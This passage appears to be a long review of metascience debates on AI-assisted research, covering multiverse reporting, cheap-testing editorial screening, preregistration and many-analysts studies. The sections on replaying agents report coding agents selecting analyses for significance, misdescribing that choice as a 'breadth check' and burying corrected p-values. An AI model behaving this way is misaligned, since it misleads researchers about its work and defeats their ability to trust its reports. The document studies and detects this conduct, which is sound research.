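Hullman's main objection concerns what institutions do with such reports. Conferences with too many submissions are turning to AI tools to help review them, and the people who build these tools need things for them to check. In Hullman (2026), *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, she separates two uses of such checks:

- Integrity filtering asks whether a paper is what it claims to be. Do the data and code reproduce the stated results? Are the citations real? Is the text plagiarised? A paper that fails has a serious problem, but passing doesn't make it good science.
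- Epistemic filtering uses signals that software can detect to judge how credible or valuable the research is. Such signals include robustness to other analytic choices, successful replication, preregistration and statistical significance.

Hullman examined 23 recent papers that linked detectable signals to research quality. She found that they often showed that software can detect a signal, then assumed that the signal identifies good science. She argues that the theory behind these signals is too contested to support that assumption. The result of a confounded or badly designed study can replicate repeatedly, and a real effect can fail to replicate because the study was too small. Preregistration helps readers tell predictions from explanations added afterwards, but using data to choose an analysis does not automatically invalidate the result if the inference accounts for how the researcher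 chose. A strict rule would also penalise exploratory work, which has produced much of the progress in machine learning.

She also shows by simulation that how much a check helps depends on the question. Her imaginary reviewer uses a statistical model fitted to 100 replication studies to decide whether to flag a psychology finding as fragile. Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether the effect was large enough, relative to the noise, to give the study an 80% chance of a significant result. The best decision without any check is then right 79% of the time. Knowing whether the original result was significant and whether an exact replication succeeded raises this to 92.5%. If the reviewer wants to know only whether the effect has the right sign, the best decision is right 78% of the time with or without the two checks, because no combination of their results changes it. Hullman did not run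 the simulation for multiverse robustness, so it doesn't show how much that check would help a reviewer.

Hullman predicts that authors will build papers to pass whatever checks become standard, planning robustness tests from the start and using AI to run them continuously. Supporters of a requirement want some of this, since authors would catch fragile findings before submitting them. But it would also take effort away from things that software can't easily score, such as better theory or a better choice of estimand. Papers would become "safer", and ideas that work well in some settings and badly in others would suffer. Hullman suggests that such a filter might have discouraged early work on large language models, whose gains were uneven. This is speculation, and she says that nobody is in a good position to predict what would happen if machine learning suddenly required multiverse robustness.

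Defenders answer that disclosure can be required without setting a pass mark. Bertran and colleagues do not require any particular share of specifications to agree. Hullman quotes them as calling robustness "a core criterion for trustworthy conclusions", but in their paper the phrase describes what other researchers have called for. Her argument against filters therefore does not apply to their proposal. In *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), a blog post about her paper with Rohrer and Gelman, Jessica Hullman objects to using a multiverse to resolve uncertainty while avoiding the theoretical commitments needed to do so. She does not object to acknowledging uncertainty.

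The answer is less convincing about what happens after disclosure. Hullman expects people to rely too heavily on any score a system shows them, especially when short of time, and authors will respond to that even if the rules set no threshold. Bertran and colleagues concede that there are too many defensible analyses for people to review comprehensively and that automated auditing is necessary. Organizers of a conference that collected thousands of multiverses would be tempted to have software reduce each to a number, and reviewers would start comparing the numbers.

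A conference can limit this by rejecting papers if the table of specifications is missing or the code does not reproduce it, which is integrity filtering, and by refusing to calculate or display the share of significant results. Hullman's own recommendations in *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?* leave room for such a rule. She wants conferences to run basic soundness checks centrally, reject some papers on that basis, and pass anything contestable to the reviewers.

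The same post gives a reason to doubt the other half of Bertran and colleagues' proposal, the disclosure of prompts. ICLR, a machine learning conference, told its reviewers to disclose any use of AI tools. Hullman believes that many ignored the rule. She cites the scores that detection software gave the reviews of her own submissions, and other authors' complaints. Her evidence is anecdotal and concerns reviewers, but authors could also ignore a rule to disclose their prompts. A reviewer can rerun the code for a specification in the table but cannot see a prompt that the author left out.

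## The case for committing to a search or correcting for it

Supporters and critics of a reporting requirement mostly argue about what readers should see when an analysis is finished. Other researchers think the search itself needs to be controlled. The agent could commit to a set of analyses before it sees any results, or someone could measure afterwards how much the results influenced its choice of analysis and adjust the p-value accordingly.

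### Robustness checks when testing is cheap

The figure of 7,000 robustness checks comes from a model by the statistician Nic Fishman and the economist Gabriel Sekeres. dyb describes the model in a blog post that summarises their 2026 paper and shares its title, *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*. An editor first announces a rule for accepting papers. A researcher who doesn't know whether her hypothesis is true then runs tests one at a time, each at a cost, and stops when another test is no longer worth running. She shows the editor whichever results are most likely to get the paper accepted, and the editor can't see what she left out.

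A long table of successful checks is good evidence when each test takes days, because a researcher with a false hypothesis usually gives up before she has collected many favourable results. If each test takes seconds, she can carry on until the table is full. In a related model, *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) shows that p-hacking is worthwhile once the cost of each extra step falls below a threshold, which is higher where results bring bigger rewards.

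Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, gives a simpler version in which the loss of evidence is easy to calculate. Each test favours the hypothesis with probability α if the hypothesis is false and β if it is true, and the tests are independent. Suppose the journal asks for k favourable tests and the researcher can run n. Let A₀ be the chance of finding at least k if the hypothesis is false, and A₁ the chance if it is true. If the editor's initial probability for the hypothesis is π, Bayes' rule gives its probability after a successful submission:

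πA₁ / (πA₁ + (1 − π)A₀)

The table below uses invented values: α = 0.05, β = 0.5, π = 0.5, and a journal that wants three favourable tests.

| Tests the researcher can run | Chance of finding three if the hypothesis is false | Chance of finding three if it is true | Probability that it is true, given three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01% | 12.5% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| 50 | 45.9% | almost 100% | 68.5% |
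| 100 | 88.2% | almost 100% | 53.1% |
| 200 | 99.8% | almost 100% | 50.1% |

The editor receives the same three checks in every row. In the last row they provide almost no evidence, since the probability has barely moved from the initial 50%.

Requiring favourable results from a share of the possible tests works better than requiring a fixed number, because the requirement then grows with the number of tests a researcher could run. Out of 100 tests, a true hypothesis would produce about 50 favourable results and a false one about five, so a journal that required 25 would separate them almost perfectly. That separation depends on the tests being independent, and specifications run on one dataset are not, as the vitamin D example showed.

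Fishman and Sekeres estimated how much less time a reanalysis takes with an agent. An agent reproduced a paper's main analysis in 14 minutes, while the fastest human reanalysis in a set of replications took 40 hours, a ratio of about 1 to 172. The figure of 7,000 follows from this ratio and a target of 5% false findings among accepted papers. According to dyb, Fishman and Sekeres use it to illustrate why counting checks no longer works, not to propose a quota. A stricter significance threshold does not help much in their model, because researchers respond by searching longer. Editors also can't distinguish an honest researcher who runs everything and reports a handful of results from a p-hacker.

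Sekeres acknowledges that the joint model assumes the journal can commit to its rule, and that the hypothesis and the set of reasonable tests are settled beforehand. In practice, authors can choose a hypothesis because it passes, or shape the set of tests to suit the rule. Screening can also fail if the set of reasonable tests grows as testing gets cheaper, even when nobody manipulates it. The estimates also rest on narrow evidence, since the cost ratio comes from a single timing with one company's models and the papers came from one association's journals.

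### Committing in advance

Sekeres proposes that, after the author submits, the editor draw some tests at random from a list that both sides accepted before anyone saw the results. With the values in the table, one favourable random test raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 91%, and three raise it to 99.9%, however many tests the author has already run. The draw has to be random because authors could prepare if they knew which tests the editor would choose. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) similarly argues that once authors can easily fix whatever an automated referee checks, the referee certifies every paper, good or bad.

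If the editor asks for every test on the list, the audit becomes a multiverse analysis. This approach is therefore compatible with full reporting, but it requires the list to exist before the results do. Fishman and Sekeres want a machine-readable list of all reasonable specifications, which a second agent checks before any of them runs. The system then runs only what is on the list and keeps a search log of every analysis it runs.

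*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) applies the same idea to studies in which language models replace human participants, for example in economic games. Researchers would register the exact model versions, the full prompts, the settings and the rules for discarding answers. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had tried while designing the study. If they planned robustness checks, they would have to list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. They could also preregister a whole multiverse, along with the rule for combining its results.

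To show how much room researchers have to select results, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. The design crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the true answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 specifications. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ran from below zero to above 1. By choosing among these, a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring "across three models" or no anchoring.

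Some of that spread may be real variation rather than analytic flexibility. Models can differ in how easily an irrelevant number sways them, and an extreme number may have a different effect from a moderate one. Averaging over such differences would hide a finding. Vaccaro presents the simulation only as an illustration, but it shows that a reader needs to know which of the 2,430 a paper is reporting.

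Horton and colleagues doubted the benefit of preregistering an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need preregistration most, because cost no longer restrains researchers. But low cost also makes it easy to cheat by running every version, registering the one that worked and denying having run the rest. The template asks researchers to sign a statement that data collection has not begun, which makes the consequences of getting caught worse but can't prevent lying.

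### Replaying the agent

Making an agent follow a complete preregistered plan would prevent it from selecting on the results, but also from exploring an unfamiliar dataset, which is one of the main reasons to use an agent. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) instead lets the agent explore and then corrects its p-value. The method relies on resetting the agent and running it on slightly different data to see whether it makes the same choice, which wouldn't work with a human analyst, who can't forget the original data.

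They first measured how much correction agents need. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, half of them assigned to it at random. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study and encouraged it to discuss how exploratory the finding was.

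Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result on 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%. If the 18 outcome measures were independent, someone who tested each once would find at least one significant result about 60% of the time (1 − 0.95^18). The agents could also vary which participants they included and the form of the regression.

The false positives came from the Luna agents' choice of when to use each analysis, not from the analyses themselves. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' code on fresh datasets with no effect, it gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as it should.

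The correction works as follows.

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis, its code and a p-value.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data, for example 200 of the 2,000 participants, and runs the reported code on each.
3. The researcher sorts the subsamples into those where the analysis looks at least as favourable as it did originally (a p-value no higher than the reported one) and those where it looks less favourable.
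4. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt and no memory of the first run, analyses a number of subsamples from each group.
5. Each copy states its statistical model and null hypothesis, and then judges whether they match the original ones. Differences in notation don't count.

If an agent picks an analysis equally often in both groups, its choice does not depend on how favourable the analysis looks. If it picks the analysis mostly in the favourable group, the original p-value is too low.

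### Deriving the selection multiplier

Call the reported analysis q and its p-value u. A reader wants to know how often, when q has no true effect to find and the agent nevertheless reports q, the p-value would be u or lower. Bayes' rule gives

Pr(p ≤ u | agent picks q) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(agent picks q | p ≤ u) / Pr(agent picks q)

If the test is valid, a true null hypothesis produces a p-value of u or lower with probability u. The first factor on the right is therefore just u. The remaining fraction is the selection multiplier, λ, which measures how much more often the agent picks the analysis when its result looks favourable than it does overall. So

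corrected p-value = u × λ

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03. It would pick the same analysis on 20% of similar datasets, but on 40% of those where the p-value is 0.03 or lower. The multiplier is 0.40 / 0.20 = 2, so the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06, which is no longer significant. An agent that ignores the results when choosing an analysis has a multiplier of 1 and keeps its p-value. One that picks the analysis only when the p-value is 0.03 or lower has a multiplier of 1/0.03, or about 33, which raises the corrected p-value to 1.

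Favourable subsamples may be rare, so the method replays the agent on more of them than chance would supply, then weights the favourable and other subsamples by their actual shares. If the agent picks q in a share a₁ of the favourable subsamples and a₀ of the others, its overall rate is u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀. In the example, u is 0.03, a₁ is 0.40 and a₀ is about 0.194, so the overall rate is 0.03 × 0.40 + 0.97 × 0.194 ≈ 0.20.

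### False-positive rates and power

Gunsilius and colleagues first tested the correction on an artificial selector whose behaviour they knew exactly. The selector chose the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, which gives a false-positive rate of about 22% by their formula. With 100 replays in each group, the correction lowered the rate to 4.2% and agreed with the exact answer in 98% of cases.

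They then tested it on GPT-6-Luna, using the simulated employment trials and data from three published experiments. In two of the experiments they shuffled who had received the treatment, and in the third they invented a treatment that nobody had received, so any significant result was again false. Under their test, a result counts as significant only if the upper confidence limit of the corrected p-value is below 0.05.

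| Data | Replays per analysis | False positives, agent's p-value | False positives, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 simulated trials | 240 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 99 simulated trials | 640 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| 102 datasets from three published experiments | 240 | 97.1% | 5.9% |

These are large improvements, although the corrected rates are imprecise. The 5.1% rate comes from five false positives in 99 datasets, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. Part of the improvement comes from a cautious default, which counts a result as not significant if no replay chooses the original analysis again. This happened in 19 of the 99 simulated trials. Luna repeated its original choice in about 10% of the favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others, and the median multiplier was 19.

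The corrected test also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance would have detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test gave a significant result 49.5% of the time. Some of that gap arose because, in 12 of 99 trials, the agent chose an outcome that the programme did not affect. With a larger effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

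### Immigration and the minimum wage

Gunsilius and colleagues also reran the belief experiment of Miao and colleagues on immigration and welfare. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used originally, agents with opposing personas again reached opposing conclusions, with average Z-statistics 4.5 apart. (The original paper's text gives a gap of 5.7, but Gunsilius and colleagues note that its supplementary figure implies 4.2.) With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna the effect vanished, and no agent reported a significant result that suited its persona. Steering by personas may therefore be a weakness of older models, which undercuts one of the main arguments for a reporting requirement. The newer models are not necessarily unbiased, however, since GPT-6-Luna also found something significant in 97 of 99 empty datasets.

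To see selection in the immigration data, Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna a more realistic request from a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted a policy brief to lead with "the most compelling finding". Luna tried six outcomes, got a negative estimate for each, and reported the one with the clearest negative effect. Where the share of immigrants was 10 percentage points higher, support for government help for the unemployed was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0123). In its log, Luna described the additional regressions as a "breadth check", not a decision driven by results.

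The replays contradicted that description. Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and in 32 of 500 others, a multiplier of 2.42. The corrected p-value was 0.030 and its upper limit was below 0.05, so the finding remained significant in this case.

The other application used Card and Krueger's survey of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, conducted before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Asked for the most statistically compelling result it could justify, Luna reported a gain of 2.97 employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). In 3,000 replays, it was 1.72 times as likely to choose this analysis when the result looked this favourable as it was overall. The corrected p-value was 0.043, with an upper limit of 0.052, slightly above the 0.05 threshold.

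Two stronger GPT models had results similar to Luna's, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1. It wrote that it would not lead with the smallest p-value out of about 30. It identified the famous study in 19% of its runs, but disguising the data made little difference. The same model reported false positives in 74% of the simulated trials, so good results on one task do not guarantee good results on another.

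AI reviewers judged at least 98.5% of Luna's minimum-wage analyses to be sound. Yet Gunsilius and colleagues found that the agent chose each option for measuring employment, and each option for adjusting for restaurant chains, at least twice as often when that option gave the lowest p-value.

### Why a list of attempts is not enough

A simpler correction is for the agent to count its tests and adjust for the number, which agents often do unprompted. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and applied a Holm correction, a standard adjustment for multiple tests, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay correction gave 0.053.

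The standard adjustment requires a list of tests fixed before anyone saw the data, but Sol's list depended on what it found along the way. It counted between 6 and 194 tests on different subsamples. Across the replays, agents reported 129 distinct analyses, many of which were not among the original 26. Gelman and Loken's objection applies here too, because even a complete and accurate search log omits the tests an agent would have run on other data.

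The agents also tended to report their corrections less prominently. In the simulated trials, the four models gave the corrected p-value in the opening of only 7% to 25% of their reports of significant findings, and none of them returned it as the headline result.

### Assumptions and the cost of replays

The replay method assumes a fixed prompt written without regard to the data. If a user reads the first results and asks the agent to try a different control variable, the user becomes part of the selection process, and a replay can't return the user to their state before they saw the results. Much of the work people do with agents involves this kind of feedback, so the method fits autonomous research agents better than assistants.

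The agent's selection must also be stable, meaning that its multiplier on subsamples is close to its multiplier on the full data. A weak pattern that influences the agent's choice in 2,000 observations may not be detectable in 200, and more replays won't fix that. Larger subsamples would help, but the theory requires each one to be a small part of the data, since a large one would share whatever features led the agent to its original choice. The immigration subsamples contained 16 of the 46 countries, which is not very small. The agent also has to choose the same analysis reasonably often, and a request such as "find me something interesting" may lead it to choose too many different ones.

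Finally, Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the code does what the agent says it does, that the agent describes its model truthfully, and that it judges matches correctly. They call this assumption "trust your agent". Their own finding that agents misdescribe why they chose an analysis gives some reason to doubt it. However, describing a regression is easier than explaining why it was chosen, and they used a stronger model to check the matches in the minimum-wage study.

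The main burden is running the agent repeatedly. The simulations needed 240 to 640 replays for each reported p-value, the immigration analysis 1,000 and the minimum-wage analysis 3,000. Rerunning the code takes very little time by comparison. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its code took to run.

### What each method can tell a reader

In return, a reader gets a p-value that accounts for how the agent chose its specification, and nobody has to decide which specifications are reasonable. A multiverse analysis cannot supply that, because a finding in the middle of the specification curve can still be the product of selection. In the immigration study, Luna's result was unremarkable among 811 analyses by agents with different prompts (its m-value was 0.23), yet the replays showed that Luna had selected it for its significance.

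A multiverse shows how much the estimate depends on each choice, which a replay does not. Suppose an agent always measures immigration by its flow and never by its stock, whatever the data look like. Its multiplier is 1 and its p-value is unchanged, but a reader would not learn that the other measure tends to give the opposite sign. The correction also doesn't change the estimate. Luna's 2.97 extra employees remain 2.97 after the p-value rises, even though selecting for significance tends to favour exaggerated estimates. Neither method detects a confounder; the replay correction assumes that the chosen test would have been valid if the agent had planned it in advance.

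A table of specifications is also easier to check later, because anyone with the data and code can rerun the specifications. Repeating the replays requires the same model and tools, and companies withdraw old models.

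## What disagreement among human analysts shows

Reporting requirements are based on the assumption that the spread of results shows how uncertain a finding is, but whether it does depends on why the results differ. If several ways of analysing the data are equally defensible, the spread is real uncertainty that a single analysis hides. If some analysts made mistakes, it would be better to correct their results than to report them. If analysts understood the question differently, their results might not conflict. Studies of human analysts are the best evidence on this, though they seldom separate these explanations cleanly.

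### How far analysts differ

In the red-card study by Silberzahn and colleagues, the 29 teams estimated how the odds of a red card (the probability of getting one divided by the probability of not getting one) differed between players with very dark skin and players with very light skin. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference and 2.93 means the odds were almost three times as high for players with very dark skin. The median was 1.31, and most teams' estimates were close to it.

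In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses about which regions respond when people consider gambles. No two teams processed the scans in the same way, and the teams disagreed about several hypotheses. Teams with conflicting answers still often had highly correlated maps of brain activity. Similar maps can produce opposite answers because each team has to choose a threshold and decide where a brain region ends to turn its map into a yes or no.

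Menkveld and colleagues named this kind of variation in *Nonstandard errors* (2024), in which 164 teams tested the same hypotheses on the same financial data. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary across new samples analysed identically, while a nonstandard error measures how much estimates vary across researchers analysing the same sample. If both are standard deviations of 1.0 and are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, so a 95% interval of ±1.96 should be about ±2.77. Combining them this way only makes sense if all the researchers are estimating the same quantity.

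Breznau and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test, with the same data, whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. They recorded the decisions each team made, but these decisions and the researchers' characteristics left 95.2% of the variance in the results unexplained.

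That figure makes the results look more random than they are. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, cite a later simulation of the possible choices in the same experiment, in which combinations of choices explained much of the variation even though no single choice did. A model that includes each decision only as a separate factor would miss these combined effects.

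### Different questions about red cards

The sociologists Auspurg and Brüderl blame the spread in the red-card study on an unclear question. The organisers asked whether dark-skinned players are more likely to receive red cards than light-skinned ones, which doesn't fix an estimand. Auspurg and Brüderl read the teams' reports and found at least four interpretations:

- Do darker-skinned players receive more red cards on average? This needs a plain comparison without control variables.
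- Do referees treat players differently because of their skin tone? This needs controls for other explanations, such as a player's position.
- What predicts red cards, and is skin tone one of the predictors? Teams with this aim chose whatever variables improved the fit of their model. Some of these could themselves depend on red cards, such as goals scored, since a player who has been sent off can't score.
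- What can unusual methods turn up? Some teams wanted to add something new to the crowd's results and chose unorthodox techniques on purpose.

An invented example shows how teams with the first two aims can disagree and both be right. Suppose referees show 6 red cards per 1,000 games to defenders and 3 to everyone else, regardless of skin tone, and that 60% of darker-skinned players are defenders, compared with 40% of lighter-skinned players. The darker-skinned players then average 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8 red cards per 1,000 games, and the lighter-skinned players 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2. Without adjusting for position, the odds ratio is about 1.14, which correctly reflects that darker-skinned players are sent off more often. Among players in the same position it is exactly 1, because the referees are not biased.

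Auspurg and Brüderl then fixed the question as the second one, about discrimination, and ran a multiverse analysis. For each of age, height and weight, they either left the variable out, included a linear term, or included both linear and squared terms. They either left out position or coded it in 5 or 12 categories, and they controlled for club, country or neither. They also ran the analysis with and without the share of games won. Combining these options gave 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 specifications.

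| Set of estimates | Median odds ratio | Standard deviation | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 teams | 1.31 | 0.45 | 69% |
| Ten teams that clearly asked about discrimination | 1.33 | 0.10 | not reported |
| 486 specifications for that question | 1.28 | 0.06 | 68% |

The standard deviation fell by 87% between the first row and the last, but the precise question explains only part of the drop. Two teams with odds ratios of about 2.9 inflate the first row's standard deviation. The multiverse used one type of regression and one prepared dataset, so it leaves out variation from model choice and data preparation. The ten teams are a fairer comparison because they chose their own methods, and their standard deviation is still 78% lower than the first row's. Even so, teams that stated their question clearly may have been more careful in other ways.

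The last column hardly changes. All 486 estimates were above 1 and close together, but about a third were not significant because the effect is modest and close to the significance threshold. Counting significant results would therefore show as much disagreement as before, despite the similar estimates.

The agreement also doesn't mean that referees are biased. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that an unrecorded influence would be enough to make the result non-significant if it had a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and a partial correlation of about 0.05 with red cards. They think such influences probably exist, such as the exact number of minutes played.

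### Replies to the estimand critique

In *Many analyses*, the methodologist tpmorris agrees with Auspurg and Brüderl and considers it dishonest to describe variation in estimands as variation in analysis choices. He reports that Sabine Hoffmann, an organiser of the workshop where they met, took a different view and suggested comparing any results that would lead to the same headline. Several estimands could produce the headline "skin tone affects red cards", and a newspaper reader won't know which one is behind it. He stresses that she may only have been thinking aloud.

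Hoffmann's point is a good reason to show results for different estimands, but not to pool them. Readers who see 1.14 for the plain comparison and 1 for players in the same position learn that position explains the gap, but if they see only a range from 1 to 1.14, they may conclude that the researchers can't agree.

The vague question was arguably realistic. Auspurg and Brüderl accept that many published articles never define exactly what they are estimating. But they maintain that a normal article would at least make clear whether its question was descriptive, causal or exploratory, and that peer review would have removed some of the stranger analyses. If they are right, the red-card study overstates how much analysts disagree in ordinary research, though by an unknown amount.

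### A sample of 100 published claims

Organisers of many-analysts studies may also pick topics on which they expect disagreement. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) avoided this by taking a stratified random sample of studies published between 2009 and 2018. It covered one claim from each of 100 studies, and 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses, with at least five for almost every claim.

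The analysts received the data and the original article and had two tasks. The first was to test the claim in whatever way they thought best and reach a single conclusion. The second was to produce one estimate that could be compared with one result in the article. Where the article reported several results for the claim, the organisers specified details such as which observations to include, but let the analysts choose the statistical model.

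| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Claims that every analyst supported | 34% |
| Claims that more than half of the analysts supported | 80% |
| Estimates within 0.05 of the original | 34% |
| Estimates within 0.20 of the original | 57% |

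The last two rows use Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A tolerance of 0.05 is strict. With 100 people in each group, d has a standard error of about 0.14, so a reanalysis can differ by more than 0.05 without changing anyone's view of the finding. The wider tolerance is more informative, and 43% of the estimates still fell outside it.

Analysts disagreed much more about some claims than others. If each of five analysts independently had a 74% chance of supporting a claim, all five would support about 22% of claims (0.74^5). The actual share was 34%. A reader of one published analysis can't easily tell how much other analysts would disagree about its claim. That is a better argument for reporting the spread of results than the average level of disagreement is.

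The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with an average d of 0.49 compared with 0.73 in the original studies. Selective reporting by the original authors could explain this, but so could the sampling. Aczel and colleagues chose claims with statistically significant published results, which favours analyses that happened to give large estimates. Some analysts may also have wanted to find something different from the original article.

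The disagreement does not seem to come from inexperience, since analysts who rated their statistical expertise highly departed from the original results about as often as the others. Study design mattered more, as nearly half of the claims from experiments had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of those from observational data. Experimenters control how the data are collected and usually have fewer variables to choose from, which leaves fewer choices in the analysis.

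Aczel and colleagues could not test how much of the spread came from vague hypotheses. They deliberately worded the claims in conceptual rather than statistical terms, so analysts still had to decide what to measure. The original article gave the analysts far more context than the red-card teams had, but it may also have drawn them towards the original method and hidden some disagreement.

### How much is error?

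Peer evaluators checked whether a subset of these reanalyses used acceptable methods and drew conclusions that followed from the results. Poor quality did not appear to explain the differences. Support for the original conclusions was higher among analyses with medium ratings than among those with high ratings, although this may be noise. The evaluators worked from descriptions and reported results and did not check whether the code matched the analysts' descriptions.

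Economists have applied a stricter filter, counting only alternative analyses that expert reviewers rated at least as valid as the original. Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025) gives the results of a study by Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues, who tested 17 non-experimental papers from that journal. On average, 51% of the alternative analyses were statistically significant, with a range from 0% to 93% across papers. The average test statistic was 70% as large as the original. Weak alternatives therefore can't account for most of the fragility, unless the experts were poor judges. Economists surveyed for the study overestimated how robust the papers were, but could predict which were the most robust.

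Coding errors are harder for reviewers to catch, and researchers don't check every result for them equally carefully. In a randomised experiment with applicants for research jobs at an international economic organisation, applicants were almost 20% more likely to detect a simple coding error when it led to an unexpected result. If researchers generally behave like this, errors that produce the expected answer will go unnoticed more often. Several teams could then agree partly because none of them looked for a mistake.

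Independent analysts usually make different mistakes, which widens the spread of their estimates and may prompt someone to investigate. If an agent builds a multiverse from one script and miscodes a variable before the specifications branch, they all inherit the same error, so it doesn't show up as disagreement between them.

### Analysts' views on immigration

Analysts' opinions may also cause disagreement. Before participants in the immigration experiment analysed anything, the organisers asked them whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau later compared the answers with the estimates from 1,253 models by 71 teams. They classified 31 of the teams as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration.

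The average estimated effect of immigration on support for social programmes was 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams, a gap of 0.033. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for team size and the researchers' disciplines, experience and statistical skills, the gap grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031.

They traced most of the adjusted gap to five decisions:

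1. whether to combine several survey questions into one outcome;
2. whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow;
3. whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years;
4. whether to include every available country;
5. whether to include the 2016 survey.

Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of the five choices that gave the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the highest. Differences in these choices accounted for 68% of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

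Breznau and colleagues had previously concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Their regression included the teams' views and their design choices. If views affect the estimates by influencing the design, controlling for the design removes that effect. Borjas and Breznau therefore left the design choices out.

Other participants had also reviewed each team's proposed method without seeing the results or knowing whose method it was. On a standardised scale, moderate teams scored 0.35 on average, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. This may mean that strong views lead to worse research. But as Borjas and Breznau acknowledge, the reviewers may have preferred conventional methods, which are not necessarily closer to the truth.

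### The dispute over the ideology result

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but reject the conclusion. They argue that a coding error effectively removed 80 estimates by four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis, and that correcting it makes the effect non-significant. Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that sides with them, explains that the regression compares teams within categories of academic discipline. Each of the four teams was alone in its category, so its estimates provided no information about the effect of ideology.

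Auspurg and Brüderl also object that the effect appears only after controlling for discipline, and that Borjas and Breznau give no theoretical reason why it would be hidden without that control. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that there was a coding error and say that nothing in the comment requires them to change their conclusions.

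Both sides ran many specifications of this analysis. Borjas and Breznau estimated 883 models and found an effect in 88.2% of them, using a threshold of 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 and found a significant positive effect in only three, the original preferred model and two close variants. The thresholds may account for some of the difference, but the two sides mainly disagree about which models are reasonable. Who decides which specifications to admit matters at least as much as how many there are, because an agent that submitted either set under a reporting requirement would have given readers a long, accurate table and a misleading impression of how settled the question was.

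The critics have the better case that the evidence for the ideology effect is fragile, since the finding depends on how researchers group 71 teams by discipline. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* goes further and suggests that the study could count as evidence of no detectable bias, but with only nine anti-immigration teams, the study might miss even a substantial effect. The teams' views were also not randomly assigned, whereas Miao and colleagues randomly assigned personas to their agents. The divergence among those agents does not depend on the human result, but the claim that they reproduced 72% of the human gap is now much less informative because the gap itself is uncertain. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues have also given coding agents the same immigration question.

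### What a precise question removes

In the red-card data, the standard deviation of the estimates was roughly 80% lower when the estimand was fixed. A precise question would probably reduce the spread less elsewhere, because the original red-card question was unusually vague. In the sample of 100 claims, where analysts had the article and often further instructions, 43% of the estimates still differed from the original by more than 0.20 standard deviations. Those claims weren't fully precise either, so the 43% doesn't measure how much disagreement would remain after fixing the estimand. To measure that, an organiser could give every team the same data and randomly assign each team either a loose hypothesis or an exact estimand.

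An agent should have to produce a separate multiverse for each estimand it considers. For the red-card question, one multiverse would describe who gets sent off and another would estimate discrimination by referees. Neither would include a model that controls for goals scored, because that model suits a different purpose.

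## Who decides which specifications are reasonable

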